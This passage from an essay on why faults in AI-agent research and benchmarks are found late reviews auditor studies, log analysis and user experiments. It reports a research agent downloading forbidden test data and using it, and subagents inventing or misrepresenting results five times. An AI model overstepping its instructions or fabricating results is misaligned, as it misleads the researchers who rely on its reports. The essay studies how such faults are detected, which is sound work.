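| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements, which does not match these figures. A standard test on the accuracies for benchmark choice, with 200 projects in each setting, gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is still clear evidence of an improvement.

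The false alarms matter more in practice, because most projects will not have any particular fault. Let b be the share of projects with the fault, h the share of faults that the auditor catches and a its false-alarm rate. Then

share of flags that are correct = bh / [bh + (1 − b)a]

In the test, half the projects had the fault (b = 50%), and about 72% of the flags were correct. If only 10% of projects had the fault, the same auditor would flag 78 faulty projects and 270 sound ones in every 1,000, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. Such an auditor can help people decide what to read first, but its flags alone aren't enough to reject a paper.

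Many of the faults were also planted. Neither system had trained on test data, so Luo and colleagues edited the code to add that fault and changed the logs to match. They planted cases of metric misuse as well. The auditor's instructions described the fault it was looking for. A real bug may leave fewer traces, and it may be one that nobody thought to describe.

Better models and better-organised records can do much more. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested an auditor on 50 claims from their system's report on classifying stars. They altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to find the altered ones. Its score was the F1:

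F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims the auditor flagged. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record of the research but 0.268 with only the report, so with only the report it found at most ten of the 25 false claims on average. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

Auditors did worse on the records of two other research systems, although those records contained the evidence they needed. One report had been altered to raise a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Auditors caught this in only three of six audits, because the summary file pointed to the true number in another file instead of stating it. Another altered report left out a warning that the same validation data had been used to both choose and evaluate the model. Auditors missed this in all three audits,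 because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Queen and colleagues conclude that a complete record is not enough if an auditor can't easily connect its parts. They built the system that did best, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

They also gave people one hour to review a paper with planted errors. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. Another four also had the research records and an AI auditor that could search them. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first. These averages are the basis for the claim in the preprint's abstract that people find 14 times as many errors with an auditor. The ratio is sensitive to small changes because the first group made only one correct finding in total. The study also can't separate the benefit of the auditor from that of the extra records, because the second group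 had both.

An audit agent also found a fault that nobody had planted. The research agent had downloaded test data from a protein benchmark, despite instructions not to, and was using predictions taken from it. The audit agent traced the predictions back to the round when the data was downloaded. Queen and colleagues restored the project to an earlier point, blocked the web addresses and reran the later rounds.

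### Making an audit more reliable

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass rate can't be trusted until someone has examined the logs behind it. Several of them work for organisations that make log-reading tools, which gives them an interest in this conclusion. Their main example is the airline section of the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors.

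On average, the 13 models solved 20.8% of the 50 tasks on all five tries, and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones. The rate nearly doubled mostly because the models had almost never solved the faulty tasks, so removing them halved the number of tasks but hardly changed the number of successes.

The same arithmetic would apply to tasks that were merely hard. Kirgis and colleagues started their search for errors with tasks that almost every model failed, which risked discarding fair but difficult ones, so they checked every suspected task by hand. Another research group had already found many of the same errors, which makes the result more credible.

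They recommend four steps for reading logs:

1. Decide what the analysis is meant to find out.
2. Confirm that the logs contain everything needed to judge it.
3. Write down how to recognise the fault, and compare the AI reader's labels with those of people on transcripts that played no part in writing the rules.
4. Count how often the fault occurs among successes and among failures.

In a comparison, researchers should also do the last step for each condition.

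One objection to AI readers is that they have the same weaknesses as other AI judges, so someone would have to evaluate them too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. That is plausible, and the DiscoveryAgent test supports it, but if the false-alarm rate were like the 30% that Luo and colleagues measured, people would need to check the AI reader's findings.

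CAISI gives practical advice on using models to review transcripts, based on its own search for cheating, but doesn't report error rates. It started with reviewer models that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases the models miss. It combined the verdicts of several models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules. It also had the models give the number of the message that contained the problem, so a person could check it quickly.

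CAISI's reviewer models became more reliable when they were given the intended solution and told whether the agent had succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the correct answer but hid the grade. Both choices make sense, because looking for cheating requires knowing which runs passed, while a reviewer checking the grade could simply agree with it.

Sharing transcripts lets other people find faults too. CAISI read other evaluators' transcripts and discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while the others had not. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred setting.

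### What a transcript leaves out

In the arithmetic study, the transcript of a misread trial would look perfect because the parser fails only after the model has answered. A reader can catch the error if the record also includes what the parser extracted and the score. Kirgis and colleagues advise keeping the grader's input, rules and decision for this reason.

Trial transcripts don't reveal faults introduced after the trials, such as an analysis script that swaps the labels of the two conditions. If the research agent wrote the script, the code will be in that agent's own transcript, but someone must review the code to find the mistake.

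A transcript can also be wrong about the run. When a linter changed the learning rate in Khare's overnight experiments, the agent's record still showed the value it had chosen. In the datasheet study, a server that passed requests to GPT-5.1 discarded the model's reasoning and left an empty field without reporting an error. A reader could easily have concluded that the model had not reasoned.

Missing steps are also easy to overlook. The AI Village agents forgot to assign their participants to conditions, and their records would have contained no message about it. A reader has to compare the transcript with the plan to notice such an omission.

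An experiment can measure the wrong thing even when every recorded step is in order. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent wrote a scorer whose scores ran in the wrong direction, so better solutions did not get better scores. A second agent tried to trick the scorer into accepting invalid solutions, and a third checked the final answer without seeing the scorer. Neither noticed the error, because both were checking whether solutions were valid, not whether the scorer ranked them correctly. Scoring two solutions, one known to be better, would have exposed the error before the search began.

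## Why these faults are found late

The error in Ganesan's reversed scorer went undetected until after the system had written its final report, and many of the faults described in earlier sections were also found late.

| Fault | Where it entered | When someone found it | What prompted the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet omitted data on debt and growth | Analysis | About three years after publication | Other economists reworked the figures |
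| Survey never assigned people to conditions | Building the survey | After participants had answered | The exported data had no condition labels |
| Linter changed a learning rate | Between saving and running | After most of the 40 experiments | The results stopped improving |
| Plan reached a coding agent empty | Harness | After two evaluation reports | A person told the agent to check the logs |
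| Length limit cut off one model's replies | Harness settings | After the analysis | A reviewer asked why certain rounds had failed |
| Two Critics started from different tests | Design | After the paper was in draft | A review of the draft |
| Prompt contained the answers | Prompt builder | Late in development | A code review |
| Model answered without opening a datasheet | Harness settings | During development | A person read a trace of the tool calls |
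| Comparison condition received the corrections | Error messages | After an early version had run | The expected gap did not appear |
| Replay held down the fire button | Replay program | Before anyone used the results | The games had more kills than shots |
| New project loaded files from abandoned work | Shared storage | After it had calculated a threshold | An inventory of the storage |
| Harness counted refusals as wrong answers | Harness | After 6,390 runs | Staff read failed attempts |
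| Better solutions got lower scores | Scorer | After the final report | Not stated |
| Benchmark tests rejected correct fixes | Building the benchmark | Two years after its release | A strong model kept failing the same problems |

In all 14 cases, the faulty code had produced output before anyone found the fault, and at least ten of the faults were in place before the first trial. In five cases, the search for the fault began with output that looked wrong. In eight, it began when someone recalculated the figures or read the code, logs, files or draft. As far as the accounts show, a test planned in advance exposed the fault in only one case, the replayed games, and those researchers discarded the results before using them.

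The table can't show how long a typical fault goes undetected. It excludes undiscovered faults, and researchers seldom write up mistakes they catch early. Suppose researchers catch 60 of 100 faults in a pilot and publish three of them, catch 20 after the analysis and publish ten, and never find the other 20. Late discoveries would make up 77% of the published faults but only 25% of all the faults found.

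Unusually, Ganesan also lists mistakes he caught early. He reversed the score range for a chip-design task but cancelled the launch before any agent started. When an agent later made the same mistake in a run without human supervision, the mistake remained until the run ended.

### Code that runs and code that is right

People may stop looking for faults once code runs and passes its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of whom had intermediate Python skills. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and an obvious defect in the third.

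Participants had to pass an automatic check before handing in their work, and the instructions warned that it covered only basic functions. Code with silent defects passed the check, but code with obvious defects failed, and a comment explained the problem. Because participants couldn't hand in the obviously faulty code as it was, the study doesn't measure how often they would have noticed those defects unprompted.

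They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. But most had not relied on the automatic check alone:

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
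| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example did not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. So participants rarely assumed that code was correct just because it ran, but they often chose checks that the faulty code could pass.

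They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measures reliably distinguished success from failure.

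Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but recognised more defects in the second. A visible failure may also have made them more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because those 11 cases came from only six people.

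Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and a researcher checking their own study might take more care.

### Automatic checks for the wrong fault

An automatic check has a similar weakness, because somebody has to anticipate a type of fault before writing a check for it. The task with the reversed scorer shows how much can pass. The agents were looking for a sorting network for 31 inputs, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 values in order. The best known network used 180 comparisons. If x is the number of comparisons, the intended and actual scores were

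intended score = (186 − x)/11

actual score = (x − 175)/11

The record therefore scored 0.455 instead of 0.545, and a better network with 179 comparisons would have scored only 0.364. The system sends its highest-scoring solution to the final check and report, so it would have left out the better network. No agent found such a network, so the error did not change the outcome.

Before the search, the system confirmed that the verifier gave the right values for known networks and that it rejected 23 invalid solutions designed to fool it. None of these tests compared the scores of a better and a worse network. The agent that wrote the report noticed that 0.455 and 0.545 didn't match, but it didn't work out why.

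### Results that nobody questions

Researchers may also look less hard for errors when a result matches their expectations. The direct evidence comes from the World Bank experiment, which found only a small and uncertain difference. More than nine in ten candidates missed the error whether or not the result was expected. Expectation may affect which faults survive, but it can't explain why people miss so many.

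Several searches in the table began with a disappointing or impossible result, while Otterson's false result matched his hypothesis. This pattern fits the explanation, but the table doesn't record how often researchers checked welcome results and found nothing wrong.

### Seeing a study through an AI's eyes

An agent's report is much shorter than its transcripts, and the auditors described in the previous section found more faults when they had the logs. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on the effect of working through an AI system instead of reading a study's materials directly. In it, 288 researchers were randomly divided into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science article, look for coding errors and propose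 two further tests of its conclusions.

The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

| Average result per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
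| Minor errors found | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Major errors found | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

A major error was one that could in theory affect the claims under test. Human-only teams found 0.74 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams did (p = 0.017). The difference in minor errors was less clear (p = 0.21).

The AI-led teams did worst, but the experiment can't show how much of this was due to the weakness of the model and how much to not reading the code. The AI-assisted teams are more informative because they could read everything and still found fewer major errors than teams without AI. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some relied too heavily on ChatGPT. Assisted teams that used it less found more errors, but teams chose how much to use it, so other differences between them could explain this. The gap between human-only and assisted teams appeared only among teams using the statistics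 program Stata.

The teams used GPT-4 and later GPT-4o, which are now at least two generations old, at events between February and November 2024. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), the published version, describes the AI-led result in its abstract as probably only a lower bound on what AI can do. The error counts shouldn't be applied to current agents. Overreliance could persist with better models, but this experiment can't show whether it has.

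### More results than anyone can read

In *the machine in the lab*, Meiklejohn estimates that an agent did weeks of programming for the song-recognition project in hours. In its second research notebook, the agent explicitly rejected a rule that divided recordings into 90-second segments, but it then used that rule in its first program. By the time Meiklejohn stopped the work, the fixed segments were in analyses, figures, two draft blog posts and listening exercises.

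A simple calculation shows how quickly work can pile up on a fault. Suppose an agent completes r runs per hour, each building on the last, while a person reads them in order at a slower rate of v per hour. If the fault is in run n, then

later runs completed before the person reads run n = n(r/v − 1)

At 12 runs per hour, the agent finishes run 10 after 50 minutes. A person who reads four runs per hour reaches it after two and a half hours, by which time the agent has built 20 more runs on it. Pausing the agent every ten runs would limit the damage but give up much of its speed.

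Speed can make a fault's consequences worse, but people also miss faults when nothing is rushing them. The spreadsheet error lasted three years, and no agent was involved. More time for inspection doesn't guarantee a better outcome either, as two recent case studies show.

### Agents that saw the problem and carried on

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

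A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished PDF, had also never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews overlapped with the experts' main criticisms:

| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and made the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | The measure might be circular | A fixed word list might measure the topic instead of wordiness |
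| Data for tables | A few failed signals can't show that no signal works | Six hand-designed statistics can't rule out an advantage |
| Data for tables | The paper made no original positive contribution | The paper largely confirmed what people already believed |

These are mostly weaknesses of design and argument, not silent bugs, but they show that finding a problem early is not enough. The self-reviews mixed the most damaging criticisms with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures.

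The self-reviews were also milder than the experts' verdicts, usually "weak reject". Because both papers were poor, the test can't show whether the reviewing agent would have recognised a good one. The experts had answered the same questions themselves and knew that agents had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

### Faults that agents found first

The same case studies also contain evidence in the agents' favour. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught it every time. When a repeat of the second study's experiment on another model seemed to reverse its conclusion, the agent spot-checked the statistics and found an error. Because that result was surprising, this doesn't show that the agent would have checked a welcome result as carefully.

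Agents also find mistakes made by the people who run them. In Ganesan's project, one agent noticed that two benchmark files were identical. Another found that a calculation Ganesan had supplied failed at a point in the known solution. A third agent, asked to review a possible planet discovery, found that a reference date was wrong by 1,000 days.

In another run, an agent chose a problem and believed the best published answer was a code with 215 words. A second agent audited the task before the search and found a public code with 223. Without that audit, the system could have reported a known code as new. The two audits of this task and a separate check of the final answer cost $2.09, about a fifth of the run's $9.86 total.

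Agents can shorten the delay in finding faults as well as cause it, especially when someone tells them what to check and when. They don't catch everything, since the same kind of audit missed the reversed scorer. Ganesan also took these successes from his own project and didn't count the mistakes the agents overlooked.

### Checks that can move earlier

A bug found late often takes more than a rerun to fix, because design choices made before its discovery remain in place. Ye and Lin tried to recheck the minimum confidence they had set while their prompt was leaking, but ambiguous instructions spoiled the attempt.

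Several checks could have come before the main run:

| Check | Approximate cost | Faults it could expose | Faults it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a pilot by hand | Five hours for two conditions | Missing condition labels, frequent refusals, unopened datasheets | A fault that starts later |
| Run controls | A few known cases and the time to write them | A reversed score, a parser that rejects sentences | A fault that no control triggers |
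| Review the code and design before seeing results | Several hours of expert time, or about a dollar for an AI audit | Unequal length limits, different starting tests, answers in prompts | A fault that arises during the run |
| Check the settings before every run | A few lines of code | A linter that changes a file | A wrong setting that someone chose |

The cost estimate for the pilot assumes that a person reads 29 transcripts per condition and spends five minutes on each. Reading that many gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a tenth of runs. For the AI Village agents, the three pilot responses would have been enough to reveal the fault.

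Controls take little computing, but whoever designs them has to think of the possible fault. A control for a length limit, for example, would have to include an answer long enough to reach it. A complete rehearsal of the experiment can also be cheap. The 14 valid runs in the first experiment of *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* cost $4.23 in model fees. But a rehearsal helps only if someone looks at why replies fail during it.

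Expert review costs more than an AI audit. In the 103-team experiment, the human-only teams that found a major error took an average of 147 minutes to find the first one. With about three people per team, that is up to seven hours of combined work, though the teams were also reproducing results during that time. Ganesan's AI audits cost between $0.58 and $1.32 each.

Reviewing an experiment before anyone sees the results also helps because nobody yet has a welcome result that might make them less willing to look for faults. The reviewer can read the code and plan, then count the missing, truncated or unparsable outputs in each condition, with code names in place of the real labels. In the length-limit case, that count would have shown all the truncated replies on Claude's side before anyone calculated a p-value. The count has to continue through the main run, since some replies still hit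 the higher limit in Otterson's second experiment.
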